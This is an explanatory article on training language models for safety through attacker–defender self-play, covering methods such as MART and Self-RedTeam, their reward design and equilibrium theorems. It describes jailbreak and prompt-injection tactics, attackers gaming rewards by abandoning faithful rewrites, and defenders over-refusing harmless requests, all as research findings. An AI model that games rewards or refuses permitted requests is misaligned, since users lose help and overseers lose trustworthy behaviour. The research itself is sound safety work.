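# Online self-play between attacker and defender language models for safety training

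## What is attacker–defender training, and how did it arise?

Attacker–defender training is a family of methods for teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One model, the attacker, rewrites requests so that another model, the defender, responds wrongly. The defender learns from its errors, and the attacker learns which rewrites still work. Any method that updates both models is called co-training. Self-play is a special case in which both roles share one set of weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

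The methods respond to a weakness in ordinary safety training. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse several thousand prompts that previously led it to give dangerous advice. If someone rewords one of those prompts, perhaps as a scene in a story or in a less common language, the chatbot may well answer it. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta describe a clear example of this problem. Some of the attacks they tried were harmful requests with a computer-generated string of ungrammatical text at the end. At first these drew more harmful responses than any other attack in the comparison. They became much less effective after one round of safety training, but training on them did little to improve the model's resistance to attacks in ordinary language. The model may have learned only to spot the odd endings, which Ge and colleagues note are easy to recognise.

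A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods. Red teaming means deliberately looking for such failures before outsiders find them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. To red-team a language model, people or other models write prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce a harmful response.

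A defender could bring its ASR to zero by refusing everything, so training also has to count over-refusal as an error. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from both harmful and harmless plain requests, called seed prompts. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless seed of the same form asks for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites the harmful seed to look innocent and the harmless one to look suspicious, so the defender can fail by complying with the first or refusing the second.

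### Rewards, penalties and games

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring text more likely. The score, or reward, comes from a judge, usually another language model or a classifier that labels the defender's response as harmful or safe, and as a refusal or an answer. The policy-gradient methods common in this work typically have the model write several outputs, then raise the probability of those that scored above average and lower the probability of the rest.

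If every output for a prompt receives the same score, none scores above the average, so the model has no differences to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compares outputs in groups like this, sets the learning signal to zero in such cases. The defender therefore learns nothing more from an attack it always refuses, which is one practical reason to want an attacker that keeps finding new attacks.

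Reward alone is a poor guide, because a model can find text that pleases the judge and is otherwise useless. Designers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

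$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty also keeps the attacker's prompts readable.

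In ordinary safety training the prompts $x$ come from a fixed collection. In co-training they come from a second model that is itself learning, and the problem becomes a game in the technical sense: what each player earns depends on what both do. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. Liu and colleagues write the safety version as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

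with the attacker $\pi_A$ choosing prompts that push the score down and the defender $\pi_D$ choosing responses that push it up. In a general-sum game the two payoffs need not cancel. Paulus and colleagues prefer this form for safety. Their reason is that an attacker could win a strictly zero-sum game by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a failure of the defender but hardly a dangerous one.

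A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. In the safety game, changing only the attacker could not lower the score at equilibrium, and changing only the defender could not raise it. The definition does not guarantee that training will reach this state.

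### From fixed lists to moving opponents

People wrote the first large collections of attacks on language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Such work is slow and costly. Ge and colleagues report that Meta put more than 350 people on the red teams for one of its chat models, and they gathered 14 batches of prompts over several months. A finished collection also stays the same while the model and its users change.

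Earlier in 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier scored its replies for offensiveness. When they simply prompted a language model to list questions, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. When they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, using the lightest drift penalty they tried, the rate passed 40%. But 78% of that attacker's questions contained the same word, an early case of strategy collapse, in which an attacker keeps repeating one approach that works. A heavier penalty made the questions somewhat more varied but less successful.

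The chatbot stayed fixed in these experiments, but Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and the chatbot together, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to imitate real data and another learns to tell the imitations from the real data. They thought that repeatedly finding and fixing failures might make the chatbot much more robust.

Ge and colleagues built a multi-round version of this in 2023. They began with a 65-billion-parameter model that had little safety training and about 2,400 handwritten prompts, some held back for testing. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and a scoring model rated the defender's replies. The attacker then trained on its successful prompts, and the defender trained on its own replies that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness. Both learned by imitating these selected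 examples, and the team left reinforcement learning to future work. Over four rounds, the share of test replies that the scoring model rated unsafe fell from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human annotators saw a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and their ratings are the safer guide because the scoring model had also chosen the training data.

The attacker's success rate in *MART* reflects the competition between the two models. It rose slightly from 29.7% after the first round to 31.9% after the second, then fell to 20.3% after the third and 10.2% after the fourth. Ge and colleagues then stopped because too few attacks succeeded to provide enough material for another round. They suspected that further gains would need attacks from outside the training loop.

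Around the same time, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, explicitly described red teaming as a game and trained populations of models on both sides. They argued that an attacker trained against a fixed target tends to learn a narrow range of attacks, because it can keep using one that works.

The idea of having one language model play both roles became prominent outside safety research. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was inspired by AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. It trained models on a word game in which the attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly, while the defender wins by guessing the word first. After three rounds of play and training, a 7-billion-parameter model's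 average score on a set of mostly reasoning tests rose from 49.2 to 52.6. Nearly a third of that gain came from a preliminary stage, in which the model imitated games played by GPT-4. The winner of the word game is also easier to determine than the outcome in safety training, because a program can check whether the secret word occurs, whereas someone or something has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

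In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained a separate attacker and defender by reinforcement learning, round by round, with an extra reward for attacks unlike earlier ones. They also proved that an idealised version of the procedure approaches a Nash equilibrium. In 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles and is updated immediately on the attacks and responses it generates. They describe it as the first fully online method of its kind. Accounts of the field often date online co-training for safety to 2025, which is right only if "online" excludes round-by-round training like that of Zheng and colleagues. In December 2025, Paulus and colleagues followed with AdvGame, which keeps the attacker and defender as separate models.

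By July 2026 the approach had reached production scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, using about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models, and they used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Most of their evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attack overrides higher-priority instructions, often from inside a web page or e-mail the model reads during a task. The evidence is less directly relevant to jailbreaks.

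### Four arrangements

The methods differ in which side learns, and in how soon each side feels the other's changes.

| Arrangement | What changes during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | The defender only | Training on a collection such as that of Ganguli and colleagues |
| Alternating rounds | Attacker and defender, in long separate stages | Ge and colleagues |
| Separate models updated online | Two sets of weights, on fresh exchanges | Paulus and colleagues |
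| One model in both roles | One set of weights, on fresh exchanges | Liu and colleagues |

Training on fixed attacks is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and developers can inspect every prompt. But Wallace and colleagues observe that such datasets are limited in size and that models quickly overfit to their patterns, as in the opening example. Training in alternating rounds refreshes the attacks, but each side spends a whole round adapting to a fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues object that attackers then overfit to weaknesses the defender is about to lose, while the defender always lags behind the attacker.

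The line between rounds and online updates is blurry in practice. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, call their method online, but they freeze the attacker while the defender trains for a block of steps, then swap the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues also alternate between the two sides in blocks of steps. These schemes differ from *MART* mainly in the length of each turn, so "online" is better read as a matter of degree.

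Sharing weights saves memory and computing, but it is the most disputed choice. Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both object that one set of weights must then serve opposite goals. Usage of the term "self-play" also varies. Wallace and colleagues apply it to their method, although their attacker trains against a collection of separate defenders. In the strict sense, self-play means one model in both roles, so their method belongs with those that use separate models. The table omits the method of Perez and colleagues because it trains only the attacker. Later researchers use that method mostly as a baseline.

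All schemes with a learning attacker raise the question of whether training against a changing opponent makes the defender robust in general or only against that opponent. It may build general robustness because the attacker keeps targeting whatever the defender currently gets wrong, which no list written in advance can do. But the defender may instead learn patterns in that particular attacker's prompts, much as the model in *MART* learned to recognise strings. Wallace and colleagues found a similar problem in attackers, which became good mainly at beating the frozen defender they trained against and did worse against others.

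Co-training could also make the two models cycle, each returning to strategies the other has stopped guarding against. *DACE* (2026), one of the newest co-training methods, was designed to address two other failures, in which attackers settle on a few rewarding kinds of attack and defenders forget how to resist earlier attacks.

A falling ASR during training doesn't show that the defender has become more robust, because the ASR also falls when the attacker gets stuck. A better test uses a held-out attacker, a model or method that the defender didn't face in training. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing defenders trained against frozen attackers with defenders trained against learning attackers. On held-out prompt-injection tests, the defenders trained against learning attackers improved faster and reached higher final scores. This result favours training against a learning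 attacker, but the experiment covered only one kind of attack and one company's models.

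## How does one round of training work?

Self-RedTeam is a simple example because one model plays both attacker and defender, and the only other model is a judge that never changes. In each round, Liu and colleagues have the model attack and defend on a batch of seeds, score the exchanges, and update the model's weights. The next round starts with the updated model.

### From seed to labels

The seed prompts come from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection made for safety training. Half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and the attacker has separate instructions for rewriting each kind.

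Only half of the seeds go through the attacker. The others reach the defender unrewritten, which presumably keeps it used to plain requests.

In both roles, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers, then its output between another. The training program removes the attacker's reasoning and passes only the rewritten prompt to the defender. The defender never sees the seed or the attacker's instructions, so it has to tell from the wording alone whether the request is harmful. It also reasons privately before replying. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement hidden chain-of-thought. The judge ignores the reasoning on both sides, so the defender can think through a dangerous request at length without penalty, as long as its reply is harmless.

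In one example exchange from Liu and colleagues' paper, the seed is about exploiting needy people for money. The attacker's reasoning ends with a plan to give the request a specific setting. The defender's reasoning lists several signs of fraud, and its reply warns about scams.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels:

- whether the prompt that reached the defender is harmful ($q=1$ if so)
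- whether the response is harmful ($h=1$)
- whether the response is a refusal ($f=1$)

The prompt label describes the rewritten prompt. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender should answer it.

### What each side earns

The main part of the reward has two terms. For the defender they are

$$R_{D,\text{harm}}=\begin{cases}+r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } h=0\\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } h=1\end{cases}\qquad R_{D,\text{refusal}}=\begin{cases}+r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f=q\\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f\neq q\end{cases}$$

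The harm term pays for harmless responses. The refusal term pays for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of both, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues leave the reward sizes as symbols. Setting both to 1 gives these totals:

| Prompt | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | **+2** | −2 |
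| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | **−2** | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that does not refuse | +1 | −1 | **0** | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | **+2** | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | **0** | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | **0** | 0 |

If half of the prompts are harmful, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1. A defender that answers every prompt, and gives harmful answers to the harmful ones, averages 0. A defender that tells the two kinds apart perfectly earns 2 on every prompt.

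The harmless seeds are needed so that always refusing scores worse than telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a share $p$ of the prompts is harmful, always refusing earns $2p$ on average, while perfect discrimination earns 2. With only harmful prompts, $p=1$ and the two strategies score the same, so training would not favour the useful model over the useless one. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that always refusing can even be an equilibrium in an idealised version of the game, when the attacker uses only prompts on which no answer can earn a positive reward.

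The third row of the table shows a slightly awkward effect of the refusal term. Liu and colleagues introduced the term to discourage blanket refusals, and it does so on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts it encourages them, because a reply that redirects the user to something safer without declining earns 0, the same as an over-refusal. The defender's score in the exchange about scams therefore depends on whether WildGuard classifies a warning as a refusal. Liu and colleagues regard the reply as a refusal, which would make it worth +2.

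### Format and faithfulness

Two further reward terms regulate how the models play their roles. The format term gives either role $+r_{\text{format}}$ if the program can separate the role's reasoning from its output, and $-r_{\text{format}}$ if it can't. The starting models don't use this format reliably. In the main Llama experiments, the base model needed about 25 training steps before fewer than 10% of its outputs broke the format.

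The faithfulness term applies only to the attacker. It pays $+r_{\text{revision}}$ if the rewritten prompt has the same label as its seed, harmful or harmless, and $-r_{\text{revision}}$ if the label has changed. The full rewards are

$$R_A=R_{A,\text{harm}}+R_{A,\text{refusal}}+R_{A,\text{format}}+R_{A,\text{revision}}$$

$$R_D=R_{D,\text{harm}}+R_{D,\text{refusal}}+R_{D,\text{format}}$$

With these additions the rewards no longer sum to zero. Both sides can earn the format reward at once, for example.

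Without the faithfulness term, an attacker facing a weak defender would score highest by rewriting every seed as a harmful prompt. The attacker loses 2 points when the defender properly answers a harmless rewrite and gains 2 when a harmful rewrite draws a harmful answer. Training would then lose the balance of harmful and harmless prompts that keeps the defender from refusing everything.

If the faithfulness reward is also 1, an attacker with a harmless seed and a fully compliant defender earns $-2+1=-1$ by being faithful and $+2-1=+1$ by cheating, so a reward of this size doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Against a defender that makes no mistakes, every rewrite loses 2 points in the main game, so the attacker scores higher with faithful rewrites. The faithfulness reward should therefore work better as the defender improves. In one comparison run, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker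 against a fixed defender, and the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 50%. This fits the explanation above, because an attacker that made all its prompts harmful would produce roughly that share, although other patterns could give the same figure.

The faithfulness reward also depends on WildGuard's labels. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, the attacker loses this reward. With both main rewards set to 1, the defender then gets 0 whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, so the reward no longer favours refusal. The attacker's instructions also require it to keep harmful rewrites recognisable to a safety classifier. Training is therefore strongest on attacks that get past the defender but not WildGuard, and it teaches the defender little about when to refuse requests whose disguises get past both.

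### From a score to a weight update

A score applies to a whole output, but the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Training therefore needs an advantage for each token, a number that sets how far to raise or lower its probability. For role $P$ and the token at position $t$, in an output that ends at position $T$, Liu and colleagues use

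$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(i)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable token $i$ is under the model being trained than under the starting model, and $\beta$ is 0.01. Every token in an output gets the same reward $R_P$, so a comma gets as much as a word in the phrase that misled the defender. Only the drift penalty varies between tokens, because it is summed from each token's position to the end of the output.

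The next step rescales these numbers within each role:

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{P,t}=\frac{A_{P,t}-\text{mean}(A_{P})}{\text{std}(A_{P})+\epsilon_{\text{std}}}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all of that role's tokens in the batch, and $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The training method comes from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It can work with only one output per prompt, which it compares with the rest of the batch. It also does without a critic, an extra network that many reinforcement learning methods train to predict rewards. One drawback is that a reply to an easy prompt may beat the batch average simply because the prompt was easy. This drawback seems small in ordinary chat training, where the method scored 46.7 on a benchmark with one output per prompt, against 46.8 for a rival method that used four. Hu and colleagues did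 not test it on a game between two roles, where the prompts keep changing.

### Why each role needs its own average

Hu and colleagues normalise over the whole batch, while Liu and colleagues normalise the attacker's and the defender's advantages separately and report that this was particularly important for good performance. We can see why in a batch of four exchanges where the defender handles three correctly and over-refuses in the other, if we ignore the drift penalty, the format and faithfulness terms, and differences in length.

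| | Each of the three correct responses | The over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward | +2 | 0 |
| Attacker's reward | −2 | 0 |
| Defender's advantage, separate averages | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Attacker's advantage, separate averages | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Defender's advantage, one shared average | +1.15 | 0 |
| Attacker's advantage, one shared average | −1.15 | 0 |

The over-refusal is the most informative exchange, because the defender made a mistake and the attacker found a prompt that worked. With separate averages, it produces the largest updates in the batch, making the defender less likely to repeat the refusal and the attacker more likely to write such prompts. With a shared average, its advantage is exactly zero for both roles. The update then makes everything else the defender wrote more likely and everything else the attacker wrote less likely, mostly because the defender was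 winning and the attacker was losing.

Separate averages matter especially for harmless seeds. An attacker that stays faithful to a harmless seed can't earn more than 0 from the main game, so its best result counts as a success only when compared with its usual losses.

Researchers who train models on board and card games use a similar correction. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model plays both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. It keeps a separate average for each role in each game, because moving first or holding different information can give one side an advantage. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) argues that a single average estimates both roles' expected returns badly and so biases the updates. "Biases" is probably too strong, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update unchanged, since making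 good replies more likely makes the others less likely. A poor average does add noise, which is a real problem with training batches of 32 on each of four parallel workers.

### The update itself

The model then takes several small gradient steps on the batch, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A^{\text{norm}},\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A^{\text{norm}}\big)\Big]$$

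where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the batch. The clipping limits how much a single batch can change the model. For a token with a positive advantage, once its probability has risen by more than the fraction $\epsilon$, raising it further no longer improves the loss. The corresponding limit applies to lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage.

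The attacker's and defender's tokens both contribute to updates of the same weights. When the next batch begins, the model plays both roles with weights already updated on its last attacks and replies.

### Keeping the model able to converse

The game rewards barely depend on the quality of an answer. A single dull sentence in reply to a harmless question earns the same +2 as a full and helpful explanation, so the models learned to answer briefly. In one Llama model, self-play cut the average answer on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, to a quarter of its former length.

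Liu and colleagues therefore offer a version with an added supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The answers $y$ come from the model as it was before the game began. It answered 30,000 prompts, half of them harmless requests from WildJailbreak and half general chat prompts from the HelpSteer3 collection. These answers included no private reasoning, so Liu and colleagues then had the model write reasoning that might have led to each one. During training, they add the gradients of the two losses and make a single update.

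The drift penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point, but only on text the model produces during the game, which consists of attacks and replies to seeds or attacks. The supervised loss covers ordinary conversation, which rarely comes up in the game.

In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding the supervised loss to self-play mainly preserved the model's conversational manner. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model, with a correction for length. The Qwen model's win rate fell from 35.0% to 14.9% after self-play alone, but was 35.8% with the supervised loss. The added loss recovered only some of the model's precision in following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions about things such as format and length, the score fell from 74.3% to 65.8% after self-play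 alone and was 68.4% with the supervised loss. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 72% throughout.

The supervised loss can also weaken the safety training. On one set of disguised harmful prompts, the Qwen model's ASR was 30.3% before training, 7.7% after self-play alone and 17.2% after self-play with the added loss. But the added loss lowered the ASR on the same test for the Llama model whose answers had become very short, so the trade-off doesn't always occur.

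### Models and data

Liu and colleagues trained for 300 steps using 26,000 WildJailbreak seeds, half harmful and half harmless. Each training exchange consists of a single prompt and a single reply. WildJailbreak also contains disguised versions of both kinds of prompt, which they held out for testing, so one of their main tests comes from the same collection as the training seeds.

The version of the paper published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers five models. Three are Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. These four had already had ordinary safety training. The fifth is a copy of the Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed by other developers. Before self-play training, this copy gave harmful responses to 99.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 67.5% for the unaltered model.

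That fifth model is a useful starting point because it follows instructions well and has almost no safety habits, so any refusals it learns must come from the new training. It also plays the attacker more readily than the standard Llama model, which sometimes refuses the role. Liu and colleagues moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, the batch size, the drift penalty or the weight of the supervised loss. This suggests the procedure doesn't need delicate tuning for each model, at least within these two families and at these sizes.

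## What does the equilibrium guarantee promise?

Liu and colleagues justify self-play by proving that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is only a few lines long, but it applies to a simpler game than the one they train on. The result also allows some defenders that few people would call safe or useful.

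### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the zero-sum game between an attacker $\pi_A$ and a defender $\pi_D$, in which the judge assigns a reward $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1 to each prompt $x$ and its response $y$. An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe response scores 0 or more. A refusal scores 0 on every prompt because it is safe but unhelpful.

Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the defender's average reward, and let stars mark the equilibrium strategies. The proof has one step for each player.

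The defender could refuse everything and average 0. At equilibrium no change of strategy can raise its average, so it must already earn at least that much:

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\text{always refuse})\;=\;0$$

The attacker could send a single prompt $x$ every time. At equilibrium no change of attack can lower the defender's average, so the defender must earn at least as much on $x$ as it earns overall:

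$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;0$$

Since $x$ could be any prompt, the defender's expected reward is never negative. If the defender gives just one response to each prompt, that response can't be unsafe, because an unsafe response would score −1.

Liu and colleagues make the same argument by contradiction. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would limit the defender to −1, so the defender's average at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

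The attacker's step is the reason to train both models. A fixed attacker can't switch to a newly found weakness, so the defender isn't penalized for failing on prompts that attacker doesn't produce.

### Safe on average

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Liu and colleagues state the theorem as if each prompt had a single response, although their defender samples its responses during training. Wen and colleagues point out that for a defender that samples, the proof bounds only the average reward.

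A small example shows how much this allows. Suppose the attacker always sends a request to which refusal is the best possible response. The defender refuses and earns 0. On some other prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives a helpful answer worth +1 with probability 0.7 and an unsafe answer worth −1 with probability 0.3. Its average there would be

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

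The attacker would do worse by switching to this prompt, because the defender would earn 0.4 instead of 0 and the attacker is trained to lower that reward. The defender would gain nothing by improving its answers to the prompt, because the attacker never sends it. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium and meets the theorem's condition. Yet a user who sent the prompt ten times would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer.

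The same arithmetic gives the worst case. If safe responses to a prompt earn $m$ on average and a share $p$ of responses is unsafe, the theorem requires $(1-p)m-p\ge 0$, which means

$$p\;\le\;\frac{m}{1+m}$$

Because $m$ can't exceed 1, the theorem limits unsafe responses to at most half of the responses to a prompt. The limit is zero on a plainly harmful request, where no safe response scores above 0. The theorem is therefore weakest on requests that have both a useful safe answer and a dangerous one, such as many questions about medicines or computer security.

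Wen and colleagues close this gap by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, even those the attacker never sends. The attacker then chooses the prompts that work best against such a defender. The defender in the example doesn't meet this requirement, because it could raise its average on the neglected prompt from 0.4 to 1 by always giving the helpful answer.

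Their theorem is that if every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback worth at least 0, then at a subgame-perfect equilibrium every response the defender might give, however rarely, scores at least 0. For the proof, let $M(x)$ be the highest reward that any response to a prompt $x$ can earn. The fallback ensures that $M(x)\ge 0$. A defender that sometimes gives a lower-scoring response averages less than $M(x)$, so it could do better by always giving a top-scoring one. This can't be the case at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so every response the defender might give scores $M(x)$, and none is unsafe.

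The proof doesn't depend on the attacker, because a defender that responds optimally to every prompt is safe against any attacker, including one that has learned nothing. The theorem is stronger than Liu and colleagues' because it assumes more about the defender, but it doesn't explain how training would produce such a defender. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium of this kind is generally intractable for language models. Their defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker writes, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well it generalises.

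### Always refusing

A useless defender that refuses every prompt can also satisfy Liu and colleagues' theorem, as in the always-refuse equilibrium of La Malfa and colleagues. This defender averages 0 against any attacker, so the attacker can't gain by changing its prompts. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no response scores above 0, the defender can't gain by changing its responses either, so the two are in equilibrium.

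The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle. The oracle handles harmful requests safely and answers every harmless one as helpfully as possible. Both defenders average 0, because the attacker never sends a prompt on which the oracle could earn more. They differ only in how they would respond to prompts the attacker never sends, so the rewards earned in play do not distinguish them.

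This is the same freedom that allowed unsafe answers to the neglected prompt, and subgame perfection removes it here too. If a harmless question has an answer worth more than 0, refusing it isn't a best response, so a defender that refuses everything can't be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof needs a reason for the attacker to keep to prompts that offer the defender nothing. La Malfa and colleagues start from a reference attacker that already concentrates on such prompts, and they consider only attackers close to it. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two attackers give to each prompt:

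$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_A,\pi_A')=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|\pi_A(x)-\pi_A'(x)\big|$$

If an attacker moves 5% of its probability from some prompts to others, the distance is 0.05. Their lemma states that, for any defender, the average reward changes by at most twice the distance:

$$\big|V(\pi_A,\pi_D)-V(\pi_A',\pi_D)\big|\;\le\;2D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_A,\pi_A')$$

The factor of two comes from the range of the rewards, since replacing one prompt with another can change the reward by at most 2. Against an attacker at a distance of 0.05, a defender that always refuses could therefore gain no more than 0.1 by doing anything else. Refusal is then nearly optimal, but an exact equilibrium requires the possible gain to be zero. The lemma doesn't establish this, so La Malfa and colleagues add it as a requirement on the attacker. They show that useless equilibria exist in this game, so equilibrium alone doesn't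 make a model useful, but they don't show that training tends towards such equilibria.

### How the training rewards change the result

La Malfa and colleagues omit the seed prompts from their analysis, "without loss of generality". But the seeds matter because they keep harmless requests in the game. Half of Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds bypass the attacker, so even if the attacker turned every prompt it handled into a harmful one, a quarter of the defender's prompts would still be harmless. With both main rewards set to 1, a defender that always refused would then average a reward of 1.5, while a perfect defender would average 2.

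The rewards also violate the theorem's assumption that refusal always earns 0, since refusing a harmful prompt earns 2. In addition, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt earns 0, which counts as safe under the theorem. Wen and colleagues avoid this second problem by setting the harm reward to 1 and the refusal reward to 0.5, so that every harmless response scores at least 0.5 and every harmful one scores −0.5 or less.

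The published proof therefore doesn't apply directly to Self-RedTeam's training rewards, but its two steps give a stronger result there. Every prompt has a response that earns the maximum reward of 2, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a harmless answer otherwise. The defender can always give that response, so its average reward at equilibrium must be 2. The attacker can switch to any prompt, so the defender must average 2 on each of them, which means every response it gives must earn 2.

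An exact equilibrium under these rewards would thus require the defender to refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one, every time. Liu and colleagues do not state this result, and it ignores the drift penalty and the extra rewards for format and faithfulness. It rules out the unsafe answers to neglected prompts and also the policy of always refusing. If the defender always refused, the attacker would send harmless prompts, which would cut the defender's reward from 2 to 0.

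Over-refusal can still occur, because training may stop far from any equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues trained the standard Llama model without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 98.4% before training. With their full method, which includes private reasoning and the supervised loss, it answered 93.6%. The defender trained without private reasoning may have learned to answer plain requests and refuse anything that looks disguised. That strategy loses points only on disguised harmless requests, which make up a quarter of the prompts when the attacker keeps its rewrites faithful.

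### Reach, judgement and convergence

The proof also requires an attacker that can send any prompt any number of times. But the seeds, the faithfulness reward and the drift penalty restrict what a trained attacker writes. For example, it would be unlikely to find a long string of computer-generated characters, even if such a string defeated the defender.

In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rewards as limits on the strategies the players may use. The attacker must follow its format and remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must follow its own format and not refuse harmless requests. They argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the game with these limits.

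The original proof doesn't quite work after the change, because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. The proof's step about the attacker has a similar problem, because it uses an attacker that sends the same harmful prompt every time and so never writes a harmless one.

Both steps can be repaired. The proof can use a comparison defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest harmlessly, and an attacker that changes how it rewrites one seed while leaving the others alone. If the attacker could reach a weakness from that seed, it would exploit it, and the defender would gain by correcting it. The repaired theorem covers only prompts that a permitted attacker could write from the training seeds. It also assumes that some defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their wording.

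In practice, training encourages players to follow the rules but can't force them. Liu and colleagues note that their rewards reproduce the rules exactly only as their weight grows without limit, and they cite a general result that a large enough weight keeps the error bounded. They don't calculate the error for the weights they use.

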